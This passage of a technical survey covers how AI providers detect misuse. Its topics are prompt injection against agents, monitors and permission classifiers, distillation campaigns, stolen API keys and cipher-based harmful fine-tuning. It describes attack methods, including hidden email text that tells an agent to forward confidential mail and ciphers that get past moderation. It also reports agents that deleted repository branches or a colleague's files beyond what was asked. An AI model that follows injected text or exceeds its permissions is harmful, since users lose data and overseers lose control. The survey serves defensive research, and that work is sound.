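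Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that changing accounts takes attackers effort and can itself create a detectable pattern. They point out that Anthropic identified and banned accounts as part of its response to a 2025 espionage campaign. It is also useful to count the accounts an attack uses up, as Chen and colleagues did for image classifiers. An attack that needs 400 requests and loses an account every 20 would use up 20 accounts. If each account cost a dollar, the loss would hardly matter, but stronger payment or identity checks could make replacements slow and expensive to get. The same checks would also put off some honest customers.

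### Choosing what to connect

The choice of what to accumulate evidence over determines which attacks a monitor can catch and which innocent people it is likely to flag.

| Evidence collected over | How an attack can escape | Harmless users most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The user starts a new chat | People with long sessions on sensitive subjects |
| One account | The user opens more accounts | Heavy users and teams that share an account |
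| Linked accounts | The accounts have no visible link | Colleagues or relatives who share a card or network |
| Similar requests from anyone | The parts don't resemble one another | Strangers working on the same problem |

A university class illustrates the last row. If 200 students work on the same hacking exercise, they will send similar requests from separate accounts over a few days. The online stateful monitor treats that kind of repetition as strong evidence of misuse. Removing duplicates won't help much, because each student words the question differently. Before deployment, a provider should test such a monitor on classes like this one, people following a popular tutorial, engineers responding to a newly announced flaw, and similar groups. The average false-positive rate can be low even if the monitor blocks nearly everyone in one group.

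A provider can limit the harm from wrong decisions by choosing how it responds. In the design by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the language model's decision applies only to the current request, so a wrong decision doesn't suspend everyone in the cluster. A provider could go further and require evidence from an account's own history before suspending it. Similarity to other users' requests would then justify closer review, but not a lasting penalty.

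A provider also has to keep requests in order to connect them. Liao and colleagues note that their method requires a provider to store and search sensitive histories, which raises questions of consent, access and retention. Storing encoded queries, as Chen and colleagues did with images, reduces the amount of raw material on file, but the provider would still need the text if a language model or an analyst had to review a case. A shorter retention period protects users and removes chance matches with old requests, but it also lets an attacker avoid detection by waiting until earlier requests are deleted.

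## Detecting prompt injection and harmful actions by agents

Monitors that connect requests and accounts look for customers with bad intentions. Once a model can call tools, an innocent customer's session can also do harm. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains invisible white text telling the agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The harmful instruction arrives in a tool result, so the user's request is harmless and the account may have a clean history.

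Prompt injection attacks have worked on real products. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists several, including a single email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking anything. The damage comes from the agent's action, and nobody can recall the data once the agent has sent it.

Agents also take harmful actions with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude deleting remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and trying to alter a production database. A monitor that checks an agent's actions can catch harmful actions like these as well as prompt injections.

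### Prevention and its limits

Prevention limits what injected text can do, even if no one detects it. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, uses one model to plan the work without reading tool results and another to read untrusted material without making decisions. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a similar idea for Google's browser agent. A separate component that never reads web content decides which sites are relevant to the task, and the agent can act only on those, so an instruction hidden on a recipe page can't send it to the user's bank.

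These limits don't help when an attack needs only the permissions the task requires. An agent that handles email has to read and send email, so it can follow the instructions in the vendor's hidden text without exceeding its permissions.

Chrome's agent also asks the user to confirm purchases and other consequential steps, but people get used to clicking "approve". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. A study with 1,053 paid testers replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

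### Classifiers that read incoming text

Detection methods look for attacks without changing the agent. The simplest method is to run a small classifier on every tool result before the agent reads it. A separate check is useful even if the agent's own model can recognise injections. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test built mostly from injections found on live websites, found that some models identify an injection when asked to look for one but still follow it while carrying out a task.

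Meta's Prompt Guard is a widely used classifier of this kind. The 2024 version, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 86 million parameters and separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. Its successor, Prompt Guard 2, is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guardrails that Meta uses in production. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) pairs Prompt Guard 2 with AlignmentCheck, a language model that reads the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed.

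Meta tested Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, the usual source of test data for injection. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated applications: banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. It pairs them with attacker tasks, such as sending money to a given account, and plants the attacker's instructions in files, emails or other data the agent will read. *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without protection, 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2, 2.9% with AlignmentCheck and 1.75% with both. With both running, the agent completed 42.7% of its tasks, somewhat fewer than without them.

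Scores for text classifiers depend heavily on the test. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists 97.5% recall for the larger Prompt Guard 2 at a 1% false-positive rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tests fifteen detectors on material that agents read. To get harmless examples, Liu replayed AgentDojo's correct tool calls without a model and recorded the results. He then planted attacks, replayed the same calls, and labelled any result that had changed as injected. He did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. He also used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code with instructions inserted.

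| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

The middle three columns use a threshold that flags 1% of harmless items in that test, and the last column uses each detector's default threshold. PIGuard's false alarms would have stopped about 60% of AgentDojo's tasks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password update.

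Liu traced the differences to the form of the training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those inside tool results no more often than the other nine. Horizon-Labs shared no data with any of the tests, but its developers had trained it on text resembling tool results. A team choosing a detector should therefore test it on tool results recorded from its own agent. False-positive rates are easier to predict than detection rates, since detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too.

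### Comparing the model's state before and after reading

Malicious instructions are hard for a text classifier to identify because ordinary documents are also full of instructions. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how the model reacts to the text. It defines "task drift" as any departure from the user's task caused by outside material, and counts it as a security failure even if the injected instruction is harmless.

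Their method, TaskTracker, runs the model on the user's request alone and then on the request together with the outside text. Both times it adds a question asking the model which requests it is about to carry out, and it records the activations at the last token, before the model answers. For layer $l$, the difference is

$$\Delta_l = h_l(\text{request} + \text{outside text}) - h_l(\text{request})$$

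where $h_l$ is the list of activations. A linear classifier then learns to tell the differences produced by clean text from those produced by text containing an extra task. On six models it achieved an AUC above 0.99. AUC is another name for AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The test included jailbreaks and malicious instructions, although the training data had neither.

Later work often drops the comparison and trains a probe on a single state. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), for example, uses the activations just before the agent starts its next output. This takes less computation, but Kale and Vishwanath found that the probe can learn a misleading shortcut. The usual training data consists of moments just after an injection and other moments from the same attacked runs, so the two groups also differ in how far the conversation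 has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length, and nothing from the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

They then tested standard probes on harmless cases that match the attacks in these respects. Across six open models, the probes flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", the same moments in the same tasks without the injection. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding both kinds of case to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%, and the new probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. On applications absent from the training data, the median was 82%. These results are a reason to include AgentDojo's clean runs when training a probe on it.

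### Checking an action against the task

An injection that gets past the filters still has to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for. A monitor can look for such actions without recognising the injected text.

*PlanGuard* (2026) gives the user's request and the list of tools to a separate planner, which reads no outside material and produces a set of expected actions. An action the agent proposes goes ahead if it exactly matches one in this set. PlanGuard blocks any action that uses a tool not in the set. If the tool is expected but the details differ, a language model judges whether the difference is benign. The approach suits tasks with predictable steps, but the planner cannot predict the right actions for a request such as "deal with whatever is on my to-do list".

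*ActGuard* (2026) starts with the agent's proposed action and looks for the text that led to it. When the agent proposes an unexpected tool, ActGuard searches earlier tool results for the passage that best explains the choice. When the tool is expected, it searches for the source of the address, link or command that the agent filled in, because an attacker may change only that detail. It can then remove the injected passage and keep the rest of the document.

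Chrome has a comparable monitor, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each proposed action and can veto it. It receives only a description of the action, not raw web content, so instructions on a web page can't reach it directly.

#### What Anthropic reported from deployment

Anthropic has published the most detail about a deployed system. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with two layers. A probe scans tool results and, if it detects a possible injection, adds a warning for Claude instead of removing the text. A classifier then judges each risky action before it runs. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or Claude's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. If a file tells Claude to upload the project's secret keys, the classifier doesn't see the file but can still detect that the user didn't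 ask for the upload. The drawback is that it can't check where a detail came from, such as the number of a job Claude is trying to cancel.

The classifier is a cascade, with a fast yes-or-no stage and a slower one that reasons before deciding.

| | Harmless real actions blocked (10,000) | Real unauthorised actions missed (52) | Synthetic data theft missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
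| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most false alarms but lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The browser agent Claude in Chrome uses the same two layers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results on stronger attacks written by professional red-teamers, which succeeded against the same model 17.6% of the time with no safeguards and 16.7% with the best ones available in November 2025. The tests differ in other ways, including how Anthropic graded them, but the older safeguards evidently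 did little against the newer attacks. For Claude Opus 5, current probes and the action classifier together reduced the rate from 3.8% to zero.

Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This may be weak evidence of the monitor's effectiveness. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models without any safeguards succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026), published in late August 2026, weeks after Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs result, described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who put its success rate at 80%.

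#### Permission that nobody stated

An action monitor also needs information about what the user allowed. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on routine maintenance tasks. The checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the out-of-scope actions that their agents proposed. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

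Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. No checker could have applied those rules reliably, so the miss rates reflect vague requests as much as poor judgement. Adding a sentence that named the permitted environment, owner and component reduced miss rates on the same recorded actions from between 67% and 92% to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. When the agents reran all the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Developers can include such a sentence in the form or template used to give an agent its task.

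### When a run becomes harmful

These tests mostly measure whether a monitor catches an attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi at Oxford, also measures when the monitor catches it. Its roughly 6,200 traces include prompt injections as well as the decomposition attacks discussed earlier.

In one of its traces, a user wants to steal financial data from a fictional company. The trace has 72 messages, numbered from 0, with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. The agent looks up the company's staff portal at message 1, drafts a phishing email at message 14, and commits to sending it to employees at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back and logs in as an employee. At message 67 it announces that it will send a summary of the stolen data to an outside address, and at message 68 it makes the tool call that sends it. The agent gives its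 closing report at message 71.

The harm window starts at the agent's first commitment to a harmful action, $E$, and ends when the agent carries out the overall goal, $O_{\text{exec}}$:

$$W = [E,\, O_{\text{exec}}] = [25,\, 68]$$

A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. A flag at message 1 is early because the agent has only searched public information. A flag at message 14 is also early because an unsent draft has harmed no one. Flags at messages 25 and 67 are timely. A flag at message 71 is late because the data has already left.

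This scoring doesn't measure how much harm a flag prevents. A flag at message 67 gets as much credit as one at message 25, although by message 67 the agent has stolen passwords and used them. A flag at message 14 gets no credit, although a provider that forbids writing phishing emails would want it.

#### Judging content or judging actions

The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 used prompted language models and three used the guard models Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. The table shows four of the prompted monitors, all running on Google's Gemma 4 26B. Recall and timing were measured at thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless traces.

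| Monitor | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | First flag in window | Injection: AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the current message, judges the action | 0.90 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.92 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Reads the whole history, judges the requests together | 0.96 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.52 | – | – |
| Reads the whole history, judges the current action | 0.95 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
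| Quotes suspicious passages, then scores the quotes | 0.95 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Judging the agent's action worked on both decomposition and prompt injection. The monitor that judged the content of the requests did very well on decomposition but was close to guessing on injection, where its false-positive rate was at least 63% at every threshold.

Much of that failure comes from how the test defines "harmless." In the injection half, the harmless traces also contain the attacker's instruction, but the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. A monitor that detects the instruction will flag both groups. An AUC of 0.52 therefore shows that the monitor couldn't tell successful attacks from failed ones, not that it missed the injected text. As with refused requests, investigators may want to see the failed attempts, but an automatic block only needs to respond to attacks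 the agent is acting on.

For decomposition attacks, even the best monitor placed its first flag in the window less than half the time. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early, often on preparatory steps. Injections were easier to time because the harm follows directly from one message. Their windows had a median length of two messages, typically the agent's announcement and its tool call, compared with ten for decomposition attacks.

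The traces are partly artificial. Gemma wrote all the completions and, for decomposition, invented the tool results. It was shown the attacker's goal and sometimes acted on it sooner than the requests called for. Claude Opus 5 marked where harm began in the decomposition traces, and a model from another company chose exactly the same message in 27 of 40 cases. The injection traces all use one AgentDojo attack template. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi repeated their main comparisons with other models as monitors, so the results are less likely to depend on Gemma monitoring its own output. They chose the timing thresholds on the test data. Setting them in advance lowered Gemma's timing scores on decomposition by about 12 points on average.

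### Where to place a blocking check

An agent can read an injection and carry out the harmful action in one step of its loop. The last reliable place to stop it is after the model writes a tool call and before the software runs it, so the software has to hold the call until the monitor has checked it. In the phishing trace, a flag at message 68 counts as timely, but it protects the data only if the email has not yet been sent.

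Holding every tool call for a check would slow the agent for little benefit. Claude Code skips the classifier for file reads, searches, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo through version control. It sends shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere to the classifier. Another option is to make more actions reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems in an environment that rolls back any command the approver blocks. Rollback works for files on a machine the operator controls, but not for a payment or a sent email, so those need a check beforehand.

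A monitor has to check both whether an action fits the user's request and whether it breaks the provider's rules. The first check protects an innocent user from an injection, but it can't catch the user in the phishing trace, who asked for exactly what the agent did. The second check requires the conversation's history and should run at each irreversible step, because a check on the final email alone would come long after the agent had sent the phishing messages and logged in with a stolen password.

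The monitor also needs to judge what a command will do. If the agent writes a script and runs it three steps later, Anthropic's classifier evaluates the script's contents. Before code leaves the machine, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private. When one agent hands work to another, the monitor needs to check it at the handover. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so everything the second agent does then looks authorised.

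Even at a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, long sessions will probably include some wrong blocks. Claude Code therefore tells the agent why an action was blocked and lets it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide, or ends the run if no user is present.

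## Detecting model copying, stolen access and harmful fine-tuning

A monitor that checks an agent's actions can miss someone who copies a model, uses a stolen key or fine-tunes away a model's safeguards, because each message can look like ordinary work. The evidence has to come from the pattern of queries, the account's records, or tests on the fine-tuned model.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

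Early research on model copying dealt with image classifiers. An attacker with few real pictures makes synthetic ones, sends them to the classifier and trains a substitute on the labels that come back. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, designed a detector for the pattern that synthetic pictures leave in a client's queries. For each new picture $x_i$, it finds the distance to the closest earlier picture that the classifier $F$ put in the same class:

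$$d_i = \min_{j<i,\ F(x_j)=F(x_i)} \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert_2$$

For ordinary clients, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An attacker typically makes a synthetic picture by changing an earlier one by a fixed step, so many distances land on the same few values. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA removes outliers and uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic to measure how well the rest fit a bell curve:

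$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ are the distances in order of size, $\bar d$ is their average, and the constants $a_i$ reflect the spacing of a normal sample. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed, and PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks within 140 queries, soon after the attacker switched from real to synthetic pictures, and raised no false alarms. On a classifier of road signs, it missed one of the team's own attacks at the threshold that gave no false alarms. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries, but raised many false alarms on photographs taken from a car approaching a sign, because each picture closely resembles the last. Attackers could also hide among dummy queries, but disguising 1,600 attack queries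 took 14,274 dummy ones.

The idea is hard to apply to language models because people who copy them can ask real questions. Even for images, *D-ADD* (2025) notes that PRADA is unsuited to attacks such as KnockoffNets, which send ordinary pictures from another collection. Text also has no obvious equivalent of the distance between two pictures. Real campaigns use thousands of accounts, whereas PRADA-style detectors, according to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), suit a setting in which a single account contains the complete attack.

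Changing the model's answers to make them less useful for training is an alternative to detection. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of this approach and found that most gave limited protection against even the simplest attacker.

### Distillation campaigns against Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese AI companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

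Some signals were in the prompts. Anthropic's example is an instruction telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Account records provided other signals, such as DeepSeek's accounts sharing payment methods and sending synchronised traffic in identical patterns. To work out who was behind each campaign, Anthropic compared network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors.

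The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Most of the messages from an account in such a network may therefore be innocent.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from the same month, reports a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, which normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The prompts told Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the user's language, apparently to obtain full reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attack in real time. An attempt to extract hidden reasoning is a more specific signal than a high number of prompts, so a provider can act on it without waiting for thousands of repetitions.

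In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers, attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Each request in Alibaba's reasoning-extraction pipeline contained a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and routed its traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved the traffic to another. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

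Dividing the exchanges by the accounts shows how differently the campaigns would look to a monitor that watches one account at a time.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Period | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | 1 day | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, customer requests | almost 300,000 | 10 days | 5,380 | about 6 |

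A limit on request volume might catch the Alibaba accounts, though many business customers send far more than 860 requests a day. It would miss the Moonshot accounts, which averaged fewer requests than an ordinary enthusiast might send. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was silently forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers, so the prompts came from people with real tasks.

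Two days before Anthropic's September report, the US intelligence agency NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar allegations in an advisory. MeriTalk reports that the advisory named six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. CyberScoop reports that it described systems for routing requests across accounts and platforms.

Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against the whole operation, because attackers can easily replace a banned account. It blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident they belong to a campaign, and can demand proof of identity when the evidence is weaker. Attackers test these defences. One company sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A provider that notices such tests may be able to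 fix the weakness before the campaign starts.

Some companies copy a model without opening an account that the provider could detect. SenseTime, for example, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries such as third-party apps.

Neither company says how often its signals flag legitimate customers, and repetition is normal in API traffic. A business that builds a product on a model sends the same instructions with every request, and each of its teams may use a separate account. A tutoring service also has a legitimate reason to ask for complete reasoning.

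### Finding a campaign from the queries alone

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measured what a provider can learn if attackers have removed every visible link between their accounts. The test used real ChatGPT conversations as background traffic, treating each network address as an account, and added campaigns of 50 accounts, none of which sent more than a typical user.

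Khilar's most robust detector first turns each account's queries for the week into a vector $y_a$, which describes how its topics differ from the previous four weeks' traffic. After removing the change common to all accounts, it compares every pair:

$$R_{ab} = \frac{y_a\cdot y_b}{\lVert y_a\rVert\,\lVert y_b\rVert}, \qquad a\neq b$$

$R_{ab}$ is high when two accounts depart from normal traffic in the same direction, however small the departure. Dividing by the vectors' lengths defeats padding, because an attacker who mixes in ordinary prompts shortens each account's vector but hardly changes its direction. The detector finds the group of accounts whose departures are most similar in direction and raises an alarm if their queries are more concentrated on a topic than those of the groups it found in past weeks.

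Khilar finalised the detector's design before testing it on 17 later weeks of data. The detector caught essentially every campaign that sent maths problems from a public dataset, with a false alarm rate of 0.3% to 1.9%. When half of each account's prompts were ordinary, it still caught 50% to 96% of campaigns, depending on the set-up, while two related detectors caught none.

The 50 campaign accounts made up an unrealistically large share of each population, between 14% and 50%. Khilar found no detector that combined useful recall with a low false-alarm rate when the share was 2.5% or less, and a real provider would face a far smaller share than that. Attackers could also corrupt the comparison with past weeks by starting slowly, which cut the detector's recall from 98% to 32%.

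The false alarms are just as awkward. When harmless groups ran a standard set of maths questions from ten accounts, as a company comparing models might, the detector flagged them essentially every time. No better analysis of the queries would fix this. Suppose a harmless group whose queries follow the same pattern as a campaign's appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks. Any detector with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ then has

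$$\text{recall} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

An evaluation and a distillation campaign may differ only in what the customer does with the answers, which the provider never sees. If a group running such an evaluation appears in one week in five, a detector that raises false alarms in 1% of weeks can catch at most 5% of the distillation campaigns that look the same. The provider can ask customers how they use the answers, and customers could register large evaluations in advance.

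Query patterns may be more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's comparison recovered at least 96% of the whole set, although the test assumed the investigator knew the campaign's size. Investigators could find the initial 30% through the payment and network links that help expose other misuse spread over many accounts.

Hiding also made the collected answers less useful for training. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement on school maths problems that an undisguised campaign did. The result comes from one very small model and one subject, and a company in Moonshot's position has plenty of natural prompts with which to disguise a campaign.

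### Stolen keys and resold access

Proxy services often run on stolen credentials, so a provider that bans every account in a distillation network will cut off some customers whose credentials were stolen. An API key is a string of characters that software sends with each request to show which account to bill, and anyone who has the string can use it. Security companies call this theft of access "LLMjacking".

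Keys leak because developers leave them where others can read them. Anthropic's September report describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, decompiled them and searched the code for keys and passwords. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers regularly harvesting keys from One API and New API, open-source programs that give people access to several AI services through one server. Many of these servers still had default passwords or weak authentication. The keys then go to a black market.

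In one case, attackers spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a key stolen from a company. A text classifier might have caught the attacks, but the account details would have pointed to the company whose key was stolen.

The records that best reveal a change in how a key is used all have innocent explanations as well.

| Record | What theft can look like | What else it could be |
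|---|---|---|
| Location | Requests from a country or network new to this key | A new office, a traveller or a change of cloud provider |
| Model | A key that has only used a small model starts using the most capable one | An engineer trying a new release |
| Spending | A sudden rise, often up to the account's limit | A product launch or a large evaluation |
| Permission checks | Tiny requests to many models, some of them refused, followed by heavy use | An automatic test of new software |

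Permission checks are worth monitoring because a thief may make them before running up large charges. A thief who finds a key doesn't know whether it still works, which models it gives access to or what its spending limit is, and the quickest way to find out is to try it.

If 1% of a service's 100,000 active keys appear on a new network each day, an alert based on location alone would flag about 1,000 keys a day. Requiring that the key also be used with a model new to that customer would remove most of these alerts, but fewer than multiplying the two rates suggests, because a customer launching a product may change its servers, model and spending at the same time. Location also does not help when a thief sends requests through the victim's own exposed server, because they arrive from the usual address.

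Customers can make a stolen key easier to detect by restricting each key to the networks, models and budget it needs. A request outside those limits breaks a rule the customer set, so the provider doesn't have to judge whether it is unusual. When the evidence is only statistical, the provider can cap the key's spending and contact the owner through an address already on file. A stolen key should be replaced, but suspending its owner for the thief's misuse would add to the damage.

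### Harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Several providers sell it as a service. The customer uploads a file of prompts and answers, and the provider trains a private copy of its model on them. A customer can use this to remove the model's safeguards. Providers usually run a classifier over the file and reject it if too many examples look harmful.

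*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that classifying training examples one at a time cannot be enough, because an attacker can build a harmful dataset entirely from examples that are individually harmless. Other attacks use a training file that first teaches the model a cipher with harmless text, then adds harmful answers in that cipher. In one such cipher, EndSpeak, the message consists of the last word of each line of a poem. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 0.2% of harmful prompts in EndSpeak and none in the six other ciphers tested.

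#### Auditing the finished model

Testing the finished model is hard because a model trained on a cipher still refuses harmful requests in plain English, so the tester has to work out the attack first. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 that does this. The agent could read the training file, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run code, and adapt a standard set of 330 harmful questions to the attack it suspected. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

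They tested it on eight attacks that evade ordinary moderation and five harmless fine-tuned models, with 20 audits of each.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Standard harmful questions only | 19.4% |
| Training file only | 23.1% |
| Training file and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus harmful questions adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
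| All tools | 56.2% |

The largest improvement came from adapting the questions. In one audit, the agent learned a cipher from three training examples and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb. The fine-tuned model gave an answer, which the agent decoded, but the original model gave only a confused reply.

The 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% false-positive rate. When Egler and colleagues allowed none, detection with all tools fell to 6.2%. Results were steadier when they ran ten audits of each job and gave the reports to a supervising agent, which took roughly ten times the work. Using only the training file and answers from both models, this version detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent.

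If ten of a provider's 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were harmful, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about six of them and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs. People could feasibly review 106 cases, so the base rate is less of an obstacle here than in chat traffic. The misses matter more, because an attacker who gets one model through can use it repeatedly.

Some of the false alarms were arguably correct, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, and even ordinary instruction data can weaken safeguards. In such cases, the provider could retrain the model with added safety examples without taking action against the account.

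Other methods look for changes that fine-tuning made to the model. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) finds the tasks on which fine-tuning most altered the model's word probabilities, then searches the model's answers on those tasks for recurring biased content. *CANARY* (2026) looks for signs of harmful training in the model's activations, using unlabelled prompts and no generated text.

#### Monitoring the model in use

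A provider can also monitor a fine-tuned model after release, when the attacker has to use the cipher. A probe normally works with only one model, but each customer has a different fine-tuned copy. Youstra and colleagues trained a single linear probe on activations from several fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B, some harmless and some trained on ciphers. The probe also worked on copies that weren't used to train it. On three ciphers that weren't in its training data, it flagged 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of harmful prompts, and its accuracy on the harmless fine-tuned models was at least 99.6%.

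A Claude model that read the prompts, with instructions to watch for codes, caught only 80.7% of those in EndSpeak. The fine-tuned model reached 88.5% when asked to judge the prompts itself, but an attacker could train it to give the wrong answer. On the simple letter-substitution cipher, both did better than the probe, which scored 96.8%. When trained only on plain text, the probe was also poor at recognising harm in unfamiliar ciphers, but adding a single family of ciphers to its training data improved it greatly.

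Nobody in this study tried to fool the probe. The test also contained no harmless messages in cipher, so a probe that flagged all encoded text would have scored just as well. Before relying on such a probe, a provider should test it on harmless encoded prompts and on legitimate material that resembles a code, such as protein sequences, compressed data and customers' shorthand.

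## How investigators find and describe misuse

The detectors covered so far look for misuse their builders anticipated, such as a planted instruction, a known cipher or a pattern of copied queries. People also misuse models in ways that nobody has labelled yet, so a classifier has no examples to learn from. Finding these is mostly a job for analysts, who need a way to search millions of private conversations without reading them all.

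### Clio

Anthropic built Clio to help investigators find and describe misuse. It turns a large sample of conversations into a map of named groups (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

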